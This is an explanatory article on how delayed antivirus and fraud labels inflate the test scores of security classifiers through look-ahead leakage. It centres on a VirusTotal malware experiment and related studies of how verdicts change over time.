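# Delayed Labels and Look-Ahead Leakage in Tests of Malware, Vulnerability and Fraud Classifiers

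## What it means for a label to come from the future

A security classifier is a program that sorts items into harmful and harmless ones, such as program files, source code that an attacker might be able to exploit, or card payments. Engineers usually build one by collecting past items, attaching a label such as "malicious" or "harmless" to each, and running a learning algorithm that searches for rules that reproduce those labels. Researchers then test the classifier on other items and publish a score.

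In security the correct label often arrives late. An antivirus company may take weeks to recognise new malware, a software flaw can stay undiscovered for years, and a cardholder may notice a fraudulent payment only on the next statement. Researchers mostly work with old data, in which many labels have already been corrected. Suppose they want to know how a classifier built last January would have performed, and they train it on January's files with labels downloaded in June. The classifier then benefits from five months of corrections that were not available in January. This is called look-ahead leakage, which means building or tuning a model with information that did not exist on the date the experiment assigns to the model.

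### Training, testing and scores

The malware detector in *Reviewer Integration and Performance Measurement for Malware Detection* (Miller, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2015) follows the usual procedure. It turns each program file into a long list of numbers, called features, which record such things as the libraries the program loads and the network addresses it contacts. It uses logistic regression, which gives each feature a weight, and flags a file if the weighted sum of its features exceeds a threshold. Training sets the weights so that these sums agree with the labels as far as possible. A malicious file labeled "harmless" therefore lowers the weights of features that would have helped the detector flag related malware.

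Testing uses items the classifier was not trained on. Comparing its verdicts with the items' labels gives four counts: true positives (TP, harmful items it flags), false negatives (FN, harmful items it misses), false positives (FP, harmless items it flags) and true negatives (TN, harmless items it lets pass).

- The detection rate is TP / (TP + FN), the share of harmful items that the classifier flags. Other names for it are recall and true positive rate.
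- The false positive rate is FP / (FP + TN), the share of harmless items that it wrongly flags.

Lowering a classifier's threshold can raise its detection rate and its false positive rate but never lower either, so a detection rate means little without the false positive rate. Miller and colleagues give many of their results at a false positive rate of 0.5%. Even that rate would produce about 500 false alarms among 100,000 payments of which 100 are fraudulent.

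Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is a poor guide when harmful items are rare. In the same batch of payments a classifier that flags nothing is 99.9% accurate. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) avoids this by combining all four counts:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) runs from −1 (every verdict wrong) through 0 (no better than guessing) to +1 (every verdict right). Chicco and Jurman (2020), in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC)*, recommend it because a classifier scores high only by doing well on all four confusion-matrix counts. The MCC is undefined for a classifier that flags nothing, because the formula divides zero by zero.

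### VirusTotal

Malware researchers commonly take their labels from VirusTotal, a website where anyone can submit a suspicious file. The service runs the file through dozens of antivirus products and reports their verdicts without adding its own. VirusTotal's *How it works* gives the total as over 70 scanners and blocklists. In the sample result shown in VirusTotal's *Reports*, 44 of 60 products flagged the file as harmful.

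Researchers turn this count into a label by choosing a cut-off. Miller and colleagues called a file malicious if at least four of 32 selected products detected it. *Mitigating the Impact of Malware Evolution on API Sequence-based Windows Malware Detector*, a study from 2024, required ten. The products' makers keep releasing new signatures (patterns that identify known malware), and VirusTotal installs them as they come out, so an unchanged file can cross the cut-off when it is scanned again some months later.

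### The two dates

Every item has a date on which it appeared and a later date, sometimes much later, on which its correct label became known. A VirusTotal file record, as described in VirusTotal's *Information about files*, includes the dates of the first submission and the most recent scan, and its verdicts come from the most recent scan. If someone downloads the record of a January file in June, the verdicts may date from June.

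The as-of label y_i(s) is the label of item i as known on date s, whether or not it is correct. The mature label, which some papers call the gold label, is y_i(M), where M is a date late enough for most corrections to have arrived. The label delay is the time between the item's appearance and the arrival of its correct label. Researchers who study fraud and data streams call this delay verification latency.

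In some fields, a late label is missing until it arrives. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) models this case with a switch for each item that prevents the label from being used before it arrives. Malware is harder to handle because a new file usually gets a verdict on its first day, and a wrong "harmless" verdict looks exactly like a correct one. A believed negative is an item labeled harmless on a given date that later turns out to be malicious, vulnerable or fraudulent.

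Vulnerability and money-laundering data have the same problem. Source code counts as free of flaws until somebody finds one. Paramitha, Feng and Massacci (2025) point out in *Today's Cat Is Tomorrow's Dog* that a dataset's labels therefore depend on the point in the timeline at which the researcher reads them. Abolfadl (2026), in *KONTOGRAPH*, built the problem into a simulation of money laundering. A criminal payment in the simulation gets its correct label only if an older rule-based system flags it and an investigator agrees, and everything else is recorded as legitimate. Only 14.5% of the criminal payments received a confirmed label. Each confirmed verdict has a date separate from that of the payment, and Abolfadl's model trains only on verdicts reached before a cut-off.

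### Defining the inflation

A model built on date T may use only items that had appeared by T, with the labels y_i(T). The leaky test uses the same items with the labels y_i(M), where M is much later than T. Both models then face the same test items, all of which appeared after T, and the same mature labels decide which verdicts were right. The inflation is the difference between the two results:

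inflation = score after training on y_i(M) − score after training on y_i(T)

The two runs differ only in their training labels, so neither harder test items nor better test labels can explain the gap. If the score is the detection rate, the two models also need the same false positive rate, because a different threshold could otherwise produce the gap. Miller and colleagues measured the inflation this way on VirusTotal files and found that it was 19 percentage points.

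Both models satisfy temporal sample consistency, the rule that every training item must have appeared before every test item. Miller and colleagues introduced a second rule, temporal label consistency, which requires every training label to have been known before the test items appeared. Only the model trained on y_i(T) satisfies both. Much of the earlier work they reviewed either ignored time or ordered the files but did not date the labels. Two studies came closer. One tested a detector of malicious PDF files in live use, where it could learn only from what was known at the time. The other retrained a detector of malicious JavaScript on its own verdicts, but did not compare labels known at the time with labels from the future.

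### An example with thirty files

Suppose a researcher collects ten files in week 1. Four are malicious and belong to a family that every antivirus product already detects. Five are harmless. The tenth, file A, is the first member of a new malicious family, and the products classify it as harmless until week 5.

Twenty more files appear in week 2. Ten are harmless and resemble the harmless files of week 1. Six are new versions of the known family, and four are variants of A. A simple classifier gives each new file the label of the week-1 file it most resembles. The researcher places the model at the end of week 1 (T = 1) and collects the mature labels in week 40 (M = 40).

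| | Trained on y_i(1) | Trained on y_i(40) |
|---|---|---|
| Training label of file A | harmless | malicious |
| Known family flagged in week 2 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Variants of A flagged in week 2 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Harmless files flagged in week 2 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Detection rate | 60% | 100% |
| False positive rate | 0% | 0% |
| MCC | 0.65 | 1.00 |

Changing one label out of ten raises the detection rate by 40 points and the MCC by 0.35. With the as-of labels, the classifier in effect learns that files like A are safe, so it misses all four variants. With the mature labels, it learns that such files are malicious, but that label for A was not available in week 1, so the higher score describes a classifier that nobody could have run in week 2.

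Miller and colleagues attribute the inflation to the same mechanism. Some malware evades detection at first but is easy to catch once somebody has identified a single specimen. Identifying that specimen is the difficult part, and a classifier no longer has to do it when the training data includes the corrected label.

The size of the effect depends on the variants. If none of A's variants had appeared in week 2, both models would have caught all six malicious files and the inflation would have been zero. The effect also depends on how many weeks the label is delayed. If the researcher retrains at the end of every week, A is a believed negative in the models of weeks 1 to 4. Its four variants may also be believed negatives from week 2 onwards, if the antivirus products miss them too, and the models would then train on five wrong labels instead of one. From week 5, A has the same label in both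 sets and no longer contributes to the inflation.

The numbers in this example are larger than one should expect in practice. Here a single neighbour decides each verdict, whereas logistic regression pools many files, and a new family often shares features with older ones that the model already recognises. Labels can also change from malicious to harmless. If the products had wrongly flagged a harmless file in week 1 and cleared it later, using the mature labels would have prevented some false alarms, and the measured false positive rate would have been too low.

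### Leakage in general, and its neighbours

Late labels are one case of a wider problem called leakage. *Leakage in data mining* (Kaufman et al., 2012) defines leakage as a model's use of information about what it has to predict when it has no legitimate access to that information. For a model dated T, "legitimate" means available by T. The paper recommends managing the data so that what the model may learn from stays separate from what it must predict.

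The fault is easy to miss even in widely used tests. In *Temporal Leakage Distorts the TGB Node Affinity Leaderboard*, Wang, Qu and colleagues (2026) audited a public benchmark outside security, in which models predict, for example, how a user's listening will be spread over music genres. On three of its four datasets, each label summarised one day of activity that took place about five days after the label's official date, but the test program gave the label to models right after that date. When Wang and colleagues withheld each label until the activity it summarised was complete, every method that used past labels lost between 3% and 17% of its score.

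Random splitting is the better-known error. A researcher who picks the training set at random from the thirty files above will put some of A's variants in training and others in the test, so files from the future leak into training along with their labels. Splitting the files by date prevents this but doesn't change the labels. Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, list eight types of leakage, and their rule for the temporal type is that the test set should contain no data from before the training set. An experiment that uses the labels y_i(M) can follow this rule fully and still use labels from the future.

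*Mitigating the Impact of Malware Evolution on API Sequence-based Windows Malware Detector* (2024) uses training files that strictly precede its test files, month by month. Its data end in December 2021 because malware labels take about a year to settle. The wait makes the labels trustworthy, but it also means that the training files are labelled with verdicts from after the test period began. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) also suggests delaying labelling until the ground truth is stable. This is good advice for test labels, but it works for training labels only if the model is dated later too. For example, a model dated December may use the labels that January's files had by December, but a model dated January may not.

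Features can come from the future too. A VirusTotal record includes counts of user submissions and votes for a file, and both keep growing after the first day. A model that uses June's totals for a January file has look-ahead leakage even if the file's label dates from January. Arp and colleagues describe a less obvious form, in which researchers compute the weights of text features over the whole dataset before splitting it by date. Abolfadl checked for such errors by replacing all later payments with different ones and testing whether any earlier feature value changed. The tests exposed three faults that code review had missed. The tests covered only features, and dating the labels needed a separate rule.

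Concept drift is a real change over time in the items or in the relation between their features and their true class. It lowers the score of an honestly tested model as new families replace old ones. The inflation is the difference between two models' scores on the same test items, so both models face the same drift. Drift and inflation are still connected, because without new families the mature labels would have few believed negatives to correct. *LAMDA* (2025), a benchmark of Android malware, attributes the decline of detectors over the years mainly to drift, because changing the VirusTotal cut-off made only a minor difference. That experiment varied how many products had to agree but not the date of their verdicts, so it leaves the effect of label delay open.

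Some labels are wrong and stay wrong. For these, y_i(T) and y_i(M) are the same, so the error can harm both models without adding to the difference between them. Arp and colleagues randomly flipped 9.7% of the training labels in a collection of Android apps. The F1 score, which combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are correct, fell from 0.95 to 0.73, and a program that looks for suspicious labels brought it back to 0.93. Late labels are unlikely to behave like random flips. Antivirus makers would rather miss a threat than raise a false alarm, as Miller and colleagues observe, so most of the errors are malware labeled as benign. These errors are concentrated in the newest families, whose variants are likely to appear in next week's test.

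## The VirusTotal experiment that measured the inflation

Measuring the inflation requires knowing which label each file carried on every training date. *Back to the Future* (Miller, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2015) used such a record for 1.1 million Windows programs submitted to VirusTotal between January 2012 and June 2014. VirusTotal rescans a file whenever someone resubmits it, and the dataset keeps the date and result of each scan. A revised version of the study appeared in 2016 as *Reviewer Integration and Performance Measurement for Malware Detection*.

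### The files, the labels and the model

The dataset holds 938,954 malicious files and 113,322 harmless ones. Miller and colleagues assigned the mature labels in February and March 2015, eight months after data collection ended. They rescanned every file that had fewer than ten detections in its latest scan, then applied their cut-off of four detections among 32 products. They did not rescan files with ten or more detections because these were unlikely to drop below four. About 80 products appeared in the scans, and the 32 they chose were those present in at least 97% of scans. With products that appeared less regularly, a file's count could have changed merely because one was missing that day.

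Products rarely withdrew a verdict. Among files with more than one scan, 29.6% gained at least five detections between the first scan and the last, and 0.25% lost that many. Nearly all the wrong as-of labels are therefore believed negatives. When they first appeared, 68,086 files had no detections, and 6,873 of these (about 10%) turned out to be malicious. Files with one to three detections also counted as harmless at that point, so the total number of believed negatives was probably higher.

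Some of the logistic regression's features come from a sandbox, an isolated machine on which VirusTotal runs each program when it first arrives. Miller and colleagues used the 2012 files only for training. From January 2013, they retrained the model every week on everything submitted up to then and tested it on the files that came next.

### Three protocols for one detector

Cross-validation, a standard method in machine learning, is a form of random splitting. The researcher shuffles the files, divides them into parts, trains on all parts but one and tests on the part left out, then repeats this until every part has been the test set. Both training and testing use the files' mature labels.

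Temporal sample consistency keeps the files in chronological order but uses their mature labels, so a model dated March 2013 is trained on antivirus verdicts from early 2015.

Under temporal label consistency, each training file instead gets the label implied by its last scan before the retraining date. All three protocols use mature test labels.

| Protocol | Training files | Training labels | Detection rate at a 0.5% false positive rate |
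|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-validation | from any date | mature | 92% |
| Temporal sample consistency | older than the test files | mature | 91% |
| Temporal label consistency | older than the test files | as-of | 72% |

Compared with the last row, cross-validation inflates the detection rate by 20 percentage points, and ordered samples with mature labels inflate it by 19. Ordering the samples removed about one point of the inflation, and using as-of labels removed the rest. The model with mature labels missed 9% of the malware, while the model with as-of labels missed 28%, about three times as much.

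File order should matter much more for a model that trains once and then runs unchanged than for one that retrains every week on correct labels. The retrained model is never more than about a week out of date, so a new malware family has little time to spread before a correctly labelled specimen reaches the training set. *TESSERACT* (2018) follows the decay of Android detectors left unchanged after training over 24 months.

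Miller and colleagues applied one threshold to all the weekly models and varied it to find the detection rate at each false positive rate. An operator could not have set the threshold to match a 0.5% false positive rate so exactly, because counting false positives requires mature labels for the test files. This hindsight is present in all three protocols, so it does not explain the gap between them.

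### Releasing the correct labels after a delay

Miller and colleagues simulated how quickly corrections would have to arrive to close the gap. The model used each file's as-of label until a fixed time after the file's first submission, then switched to the mature label. They retrained the model every seven days, without help from human experts, and compared the results at a false positive rate of 1%.

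| Training labels | Detection rate | Points below 92% | Share of the 16-point gap left |
|---|---|---|---|
| As-of labels only | 76% | 16 | 100% |
| Mature label released after 4 weeks | 80% | 12 | 75% |
| Mature label released after 1 week | 84% | 8 | 50% |
| Mature labels throughout | 92% | 0 | 0% |

Miller and colleagues put the remaining gap after a one-week release at about nine points, which rounding could explain. So half of the gap, or slightly more, comes from files in their first week. That share is surprisingly large, because with a one-week release only files from the past week can still carry a wrong label at retraining, and the training set reaches back at least a year. Wrong labels on the newest files probably do more damage than the same number on old ones because next week's malware resembles last week's more than last year's.

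The other half splits evenly. Getting the label after one week instead of four adds four points, and getting it after four weeks instead of whenever someone resubmits the file adds another four. Diligently correcting old labels would help, but a detector that has to work next week mostly needs correct labels for files a few days old.

The gap was 19 points at a false positive rate of 0.5% and 16 points at 1%. The shares in the table are for the 1% rate and might differ at 0.5%.

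### Labels that nobody had looked up

An as-of label in this experiment is the result of the last scan on record, which may be old. Suppose a file was submitted only once, in February 2012, when two products flagged it. It would count as harmless in every weekly model up to June 2014, even if 20 products could detect it by March 2012 and a rescan any time after that would have revealed the correct label. The 19 points therefore include both corrections that did not exist yet and corrections that existed but were missing from the database. Only the corrections that did not exist yet are unavoidable for someone who builds a detector. Miller and colleagues accept this and call their estimate of accuracy conservative.

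The delayed-release experiment puts an upper bound on how much of the gap stale labels can explain. Releasing the mature label after a week is equivalent to rescanning the file then with products that already give their 2015 verdicts. Real products take longer to reach those verdicts. Miller and colleagues cite a report by the security company Damballa that 72% of malware was detected within a week and 93% within a month. Rescanning every file from the age of one week onwards would therefore have raised detection to less than 84% and recovered at most half of the 16 points. The bound for rescans that begin at four weeks is 80%, and real rescans would probably come closer to it, since products detect most malware by then. Neither figure covers corrections that daily rescans might have caught during the first week.

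Even on the interpretation least favourable to the claim, weekly or monthly rescans would have left a substantial gap. But a company that rescans its files regularly should expect less than 19 points of inflation.

### What else could have enlarged the gap

Miller and colleagues also count resubmissions in the test set, so popular files weigh more. They note that harmless files raise more false alarms on their first scan, because those files have not yet been in the training data. Some test files must therefore be ones on which the model has already trained. For a repeated file, the mature training label is also the correct test answer, and some features are specific enough for the model to reproduce it. In a model that Miller and colleagues trained on the whole dataset, the feature with the largest malicious weight was the hash (a kind of fingerprint) of one section of a program file. Counting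 repeated files is reasonable because operators do meet the same files repeatedly. But the 19-point inflation was measured on new and repeated files together, and it could differ for files that nobody had seen before.

The dataset's class balance may also matter. Malware outnumbers harmless files by about eight to one, so a small share of undetected malware can make up a large share of the files labelled harmless. If 3% of the malware (an invented figure) were wrongly labelled harmless at some retraining date, that would add about 28,000 files across the dataset to the 113,000 that really are harmless, and one "harmless" label in five would be wrong. If the class sizes were swapped, the same 3% would make fewer than one such label in 250 wrong.

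The training procedure amplifies the effect of these labels by penalising an error on a file labelled harmless about 33 times as heavily as an error on one labelled malicious. This weighting helps keep false alarms rare. Miller and colleagues chose their settings on files outside the evaluation. A weighting tuned for as-of labels, with less weight on the "harmless" ones, might have recovered part of the loss without any new information.

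Using the antivirus industry's final opinion for both training and testing may also be a problem. Suppose that by 2015 four products wrongly agreed that a harmless toolbar was malicious. A model trained on mature labels would learn this mistake, and repeating it in the test would count as a correct detection. A model trained on the labels of 2013 might classify the toolbar correctly and be marked wrong. Some of the 19 points could therefore reflect agreement with the vendors of 2015 instead of better detection, but the experiment can't show how many.

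Miller and colleagues discuss a related circularity in their comparison of the detector with the antivirus products. A product that wrongly flags a harmless file helps push that file over the limit of four detections, and once the file is over the limit, the product's error counts as a correct detection. Mature labels therefore make the vendors' false positive rates look lower than they are. The detector's output does not count toward the labels, so the comparison is, if anything, biased against it. The circularity does not affect the comparison of the three protocols, which does not evaluate the vendors' products.

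The claim covers only detectors that judge a Windows program by its contents and behaviour. Miller and colleagues exclude metadata-based detectors, as well as family classification, the task of deciding which kind of malware a file belongs to. Family labels change in their own ways, and the 19 points don't measure the inflation in family classification.

### Paying for labels sooner

Human analysts can supply a label before the vendors catch up. Miller and colleagues built this into their detector and simulated it. At each retraining the system sorts the training files as follows:

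1. If enough antivirus products already flag a file, it counts as malicious and needs no review.
2. If the products do not flag it but the current model gives it a score above a high threshold, the model's verdict prevails and the file also counts as malicious.
3. Of the files that remain, those with the highest scores go to an analyst, up to a fixed budget.
4. All the others count as harmless.

Uncertainty sampling, the usual way to choose files for an analyst to review, picks those the model is least sure about. Miller and colleagues instead pick files that the vendors consider harmless but the model flags as suspicious. These labels are the most likely to be wrong, and correcting them changes the model most. Files that the analyst confirms as harmless also get extra weight in training, to offset the many unreviewed files that are only believed to be harmless. With 80 reviews a day and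 a false positive rate of 0.1%, this selection and weighting together detected 17 percentage points more malware than uncertainty sampling did.

At a false positive rate of 0.5%, ten reviews a day raised detection from 72% to 77%, and 80 reviews a day raised it to 89%, closing 17 points of the 19-point gap. If reviews continued at that higher rate through the 18 months of testing, they would total about 44,000, or 4% of the dataset, so a small set of well-chosen labels raised detection nearly as much as mature labels for every file. The system also detected 44% of the malicious files that none of the 32 products flagged on first appearance, at an overall false positive rate of 1%.

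The experiment simulated each analyst review by looking up the file's mature label. A review simulated for 2013 could therefore use a verdict that vendors would agree on only in 2015, so the 89% itself depends on labels from the future. That figure is a fair estimate for a real company only if the company's analysts can reach the same verdict from the file alone.

Miller and colleagues tested this assumption by making the reviewers err at random. With reviewers who recognised 80% of the malware and wrongly condemned 5% of the harmless files, detection at a false positive rate of 1% was 85%, against 90% with perfect reviewers. At a false positive rate of 0.5%, detection with the error-prone reviewers was still 82%, ten points better than with no reviews. These results are encouraging, but random errors are a mild test because analysts are more likely to fail on carefully disguised malware,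 whose variants would then all get the same wrong label.

The reviews would also take a lot of labour. Experts told Miller and colleagues that labelling one file takes about an hour, so 80 reviews a day would take ten analysts eight hours each. An attacker who knew the selection rule could also flood the analysts with suspicious-looking files.

The number 80 in *Back to the Future* is a simulation setting, chosen near the point where further reviews bring little benefit. Later researchers have read it as a fact about companies, although nobody measured it. *TESSERACT* credits Miller and colleagues with an estimate that an average company could label 80 objects a day by hand. Botacin and Gomes (2024), in *Towards more realistic evaluations*, cite the same study for the claim that analysts at antivirus companies can handle only around 80 queries a day.

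### Earlier work and later measurements

In some of the earlier studies that Miller and colleagues reviewed, researchers ordered the malicious files by time but not the harmless ones. In others, they shuffled a collection, split it into batches and treated each batch as a day. The test of the self-training JavaScript detector came closest to measuring the effect of label delay, because its developers also trained it on labels produced after all the data had come in. But the difference between their two results includes the detector's own accumulated mistakes, so it does not isolate that effect.

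No one appears to have repeated the three-protocol comparison on newer malware. In his dissertation, *Scalable Platform for Malicious Content Detection Integrating Machine Learning and Manual Review*, Miller announced the release of the code and 3% of the data, enough to run the experiment on a single machine. He warned that detection would differ with so little training data. A rerun with this release could check the calculations, but it would use the same files from 2012 to 2014.

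The closest later work, *ActDroid* (Muzaffar, Ragab Hassen and colleagues, 2024), simulates label delays on 62,000 malicious and 62,000 harmless Android apps dated from the end of 2018 to April 2021. Its models learned from one app at a time, either as soon as the app appeared or after a delay averaging about 40 days. The best accuracy was 97% with instant labels and 91% with delayed ones, but these two figures come from models with different features. The loss varied widely by feature set. Accuracy fell from 93% to 89% for models based on permissions, and from 97% to 78% for models based on the program's calls to the operating system.

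The sources of the malware gave no release dates, so Muzaffar and colleagues assumed that every malicious app had come out 40 days before its VirusTotal report. That figure was the average delay in their dataset, which must have come from the harmless apps, since only those had known release dates. Malware may well reach VirusTotal after a shorter or longer delay.

Botacin and Gomes split DREBIN, an older collection of Android apps, into about 250 chronological batches of 500 apps. Their model retrained only when a monitoring program detected that its verdicts had begun to disagree with the true labels. They then delayed the true labels by a set number of batches. Averaged over the whole period, the detection rate was 42% without delay, 24% with a delay of 40 batches and 1% with a delay of 90, although a delay of 30 gave a slightly better result than one of 20. Late labels lowered detection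 mainly because the monitor detected the drift late, so the model kept running without an update. This could not happen under Miller and colleagues' weekly retraining schedule. Batches also have no fixed length in days, so these delays are hard to convert into calendar time.

In an earlier simulation on a different collection of Android apps, *Machine Learning (In) Security* (2020) found that adding a drift detector improved the detection rate considerably when labels were instant. When labels arrived late, models with a drift detector caught less malware than models without one, because by the time the detector reacted, the labels it learned from described outdated malware.

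All three simulations support Miller and colleagues' finding that tests with instant labels are too optimistic. However, they simulate labels that are missing until they arrive, while the late labels in the VirusTotal experiment are wrong at first. Studies of vulnerable source code have also examined labels that start out wrong, and dating the labels lowered the MCC there too. For malware, the 19 points from the VirusTotal experiment remain the only direct measurement of this effect.

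A new measurement would need a dated history of verdicts for recent files, which the settled labels in a typical dataset do not provide. In *EMBER2024* (2025), a large malware benchmark, a file counts as harmless only if no product detects it in a rescan at least 30 days after its first submission. Training a detector on such labels uses information that would not have been available during a file's first month. That month accounts for about three quarters of the gap in the delayed-release experiment.

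## How antivirus verdicts on the same file change

Late labels can inflate a detector's score only if some labels changed between the training date and the final scan. The file stays the same, so every change comes from the antivirus products or from how VirusTotal runs them.

### Why the count moves

Most verdict changes follow an update in which a vendor adds a signature or withdraws a false alarm. For *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines* (2020), Zhu, Shi and colleagues scanned about 14,000 Windows programs every day for a year. They traced 67% of changed verdicts to such updates. Another 3% arose because VirusTotal runs several copies of each product and doesn't update them all at once, so it could scan a file with the new version on Monday and the old one on Tuesday. In 15% of cases, the same version of a product, with the same update date, gave different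 verdicts on consecutive scans, which Zhu and colleagues could not explain. For the remaining 15%, the scan reports lacked the data to find a cause.

Vendors also license each other's engines, the part of a product that inspects files. Rashed and Suarez-Tangil report in *An Analysis of Android Malware Classification Services* that Emsisoft, Tencent and G Data use BitDefender's engine, F-Secure uses Avira's, and Qihoo 360 uses both. Zhu and colleagues found a group of six products, including BitDefender, G Data and Emsisoft, in which any two gave nearly identical sequences of verdicts on about 98% of the files. One new signature can therefore add several detections to a file's count at once. Other products, most of all AegisLab, F-Secure, Comodo and Arcabit, tended to change their verdicts within a week of another product's change. This pattern is consistent with copying, but Zhu and colleagues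 note that it could also arise if these vendors just react more slowly to the same outside blacklist.

The list of products changes too. During the year of scanning, nine products joined VirusTotal and four left. A product can also disappear from one file's report while still appearing in others.

A researcher sees these changes only if somebody requests a new scan. *Enhancing Malware Fingerprinting through Analysis of Evasive Techniques* (2025) describes how VirusTotal first looks for a submitted file in its database and forwards it to the vendors only if it has no stored result. *Towards Accurate Labeling of Android Apps for Reliable Malware Detection* (Salem, 2020) reports that academic licences gave no access to earlier reports. A researcher who wants the as-of label should save the stored report before requesting a rescan.

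### From a count to a label

Let d_i(s) be the number of products that flag file i in its latest scan up to date s. With a cut-off of t, the label y_i(s) is "malicious" if d_i(s) ≥ t and "harmless" otherwise. Even a large change in the count doesn't change the label unless the count crosses t. The table shows five scans of a hypothetical malicious file.

| Scan | What changed | Detections | Label at t = 2 | Label at t = 5 |
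|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | One product flags the file | 1 | harmless | harmless |
| Week 3 | A vendor adds a signature, and three products that license its engine follow | 5 | malicious | malicious |
| Week 6 | The product from week 1 withdraws its verdict | 4 | malicious | harmless |
| Week 8 | Two more vendors add signatures | 6 | malicious | malicious |
| Week 12 | Three products are missing from the report | 3 | malicious | harmless |

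The label changes once at t = 2 and four times at t = 5. If a researcher dates a model to week 1 but collects the labels in week 8, the model learns something about this file that nobody knew in week 1, at either cut-off. If the researcher collects the labels in week 12 with t = 5, the file has the same label as in week 1, so it causes no look-ahead leakage, but the label is wrong.

Among the files Miller and colleagues rescanned, 29.6% gained at least five detections, but this is not the share whose labels changed. A file that goes from 20 detections to 25 was already labelled malicious under their cut-off of four.

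### Fourteen thousand files, scanned daily

Zhu and colleagues chose 14,423 Windows programs that users first submitted on 31 August 2018. At least one product flagged about half of them that day, and none flagged the rest. The researchers requested daily rescans of every file until 30 September 2019, obtained data on 378 of the 396 days, and analysed the verdicts of 65 products.

The researchers counted 2.57 million verdict changes. More than two thirds came from brief glitches, in which a product changed its verdict and then changed it back the next day. One product, AegisLab, produced 14% of all changes. Only about 19% of the files that no product flagged on the first day stayed unflagged all year.

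The verdicts of individual products hardly settled. Fifty days after submission, all 65 products had reached their final verdicts on only 9.4% of the files, and that share grew very slowly until the last weeks, when little time was left for another change. The five products that changed their verdicts least had all reached their final verdicts on 88% of the files on the first day and 95% by day 77. But one of the five, Avast-Mobile, labeled every file harmless throughout, so a product's verdicts may be stable only because it detects nothing.

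Labels based on a cut-off number of detections were much more stable, because many of the changes in individual products' verdicts cancelled each other out or left the count far from the cut-off.

| Cut-off t | Harmless on every day | Label changed at least once | Malicious on every day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 42% | 49% |
| 2 | 48% | 3% | 49% |
| 40 | 53% | 30% | 16% |

Fewer than 10% of the files changed label at each cut-off from 2 to 31, compared with 45% at a cut-off of 50. This evidence suggests that researchers have often chosen poor labelling methods. Zhu and colleagues surveyed 115 papers that used VirusTotal. Of the 93 papers whose labelling method they could identify, 50 used a cut-off of one. Of all 115, 104 took their labels from a single scan.

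The figures also put an upper limit on the leakage these files could cause. At a cut-off of two, 442 files changed label at some point and 6,975 were always labelled harmless. Even if all 442 were first labelled harmless and later malicious, they would be only 6% of the files labelled harmless on the first day. At a cut-off of 40, the same calculation gives 36%, so the choice of cut-off alone changes the upper limit sixfold. The size of the leakage depends on how many labels change between the training date and the final scan, and how much it inflates test results also depends on which files change.

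Some label changes are one-day glitches, which carry no information about the file. They add noise to the training labels regardless of when the researcher collects them, but they don't leak information from the future. Removing them lowers the share of files that changed label at a cut-off of one from 42% to 14%. Zhu and colleagues recommend scanning a file on three consecutive days to find and remove glitches.

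A stable label may also be wrong. To check correctness, Zhu and colleagues made 120 new malware samples by obfuscating four known ransomware programs, that is, scrambling their code to make it harder to analyse. They also used 236 harmless programs, 80 of which they obfuscated. The antivirus products recognised more of the malware after about three months than on the first day. However, about a quarter of the products flagged more than 70% of the obfuscated harmless programs.

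Cut-offs between 2 and 15 worked well when the harmless programs were not obfuscated. When they were obfuscated, only cut-offs between about 45 and 55 caught half of the malware while keeping at least 95% of the alarms correct. In the main collection, cut-offs that high made the labels unstable. A researcher with many obfuscated harmless files may therefore have to choose between stable and accurate labels. The samples were derived from only four ransomware programs, however, so they give limited support for the exact numbers.

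### Android apps that gained and lost detections

The clearest case comes from Piggybacking, a collection that pairs original Android apps with malicious copies. In *Don't Pick the Cherry* (Salem, Banescu and Pretschner, 2019), a detector classified an app labeled malicious as harmless because its code was identical to that of an app labeled harmless. VirusTotal had last scanned both apps in 2013, when 14 products flagged the first and none flagged the second. After a rescan in late 2018, 17 products flagged each of them. The app labeled harmless was another copy of the same adware (software that shows unwanted advertisements).

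The count had fallen by April 2019, when Salem, Banescu and Pretschner (2020), in *Maat*, rescanned the two apps and found 10 detections for the "harmless" one and 11 for its twin. At a cut-off of one detection, the first app would have changed from harmless to malicious and stayed malicious. At a cut-off of 11, it would have been harmless in 2013, malicious in 2018 and harmless again six months later.

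The number of products that detect a file can fall because vendors have corrected a false alarm or because products are missing from the report. To tell the two apart, Salem analysed 100 apps from 2019 by hand, found ten malicious ones, and compared their VirusTotal reports of 27 September and 8 November 2019. One malicious app fell from five detections to three. ESET-NOD32, Fortinet and Ikarus had flagged it in September but were missing from the November report, while Cyren had begun to flag it. Another fell from six detections to one, because the same three products and Yandex were missing and Cyren had withdrawn its verdict. Fortinet and Ikarus were added to the reports on other apps during the same six weeks, so VirusTotal had not retired them. Salem found no explanation for the missing products.

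At a cut-off of four, the September reports labelled eight of the ten malicious apps correctly, and the November reports only six. The MCC of the labels fell from 0.89 to 0.76, although the labels of the harmless apps did not get worse. Ten malicious apps are too few to estimate how often this happens, but they show that a later label can be worse than an earlier one. If many correct detections disappear, training on y_i(M) could produce a lower score than training on y_i(T), making the inflation negative. Miller and colleagues reduced this risk by leaving out products that appeared irregularly, which may partly explain why they saw so few large losses.

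Labels that require many detections are the most affected when antivirus products stop flagging a file. AMD, a collection of 24,553 malicious Android apps, included only apps that at least half of the products flagged. When Salem and colleagues rescanned the collection in the winter of 2018–19, only 52% of the apps still met that threshold, though all but one had at least one detection.

Waiting also does not help with malware that no vendor ever recognises. One of Salem's students built a ransomware version of the email app K-9 Mail, and every antivirus product labelled it harmless for three years, even after rescans.

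### What relabelling did to detectors

Salem and colleagues also measured how the age of the labels and the labelling rule affect a detector's score. Their detector compares each app with a store of labelled reference apps, using three methods in turn. They ran each method separately on three test collections, with four ways of labelling and several settings, for a total of 132 experiments. After choosing the best settings, they compared the complete detector's accuracy on the apps it could classify under every way of labelling.

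| Test apps | Original labels | Rescanned, at least one detection | Rescanned, at least half of products |
|---|---|---|---|
| 267 malicious copies from Piggybacking | 72% | 99% | 97% |
| 468 original apps from Piggybacking | 99% | 94% | 75% |
| 685 malicious apps from Malgenome, an older collection | 90% | 93% | 99% |

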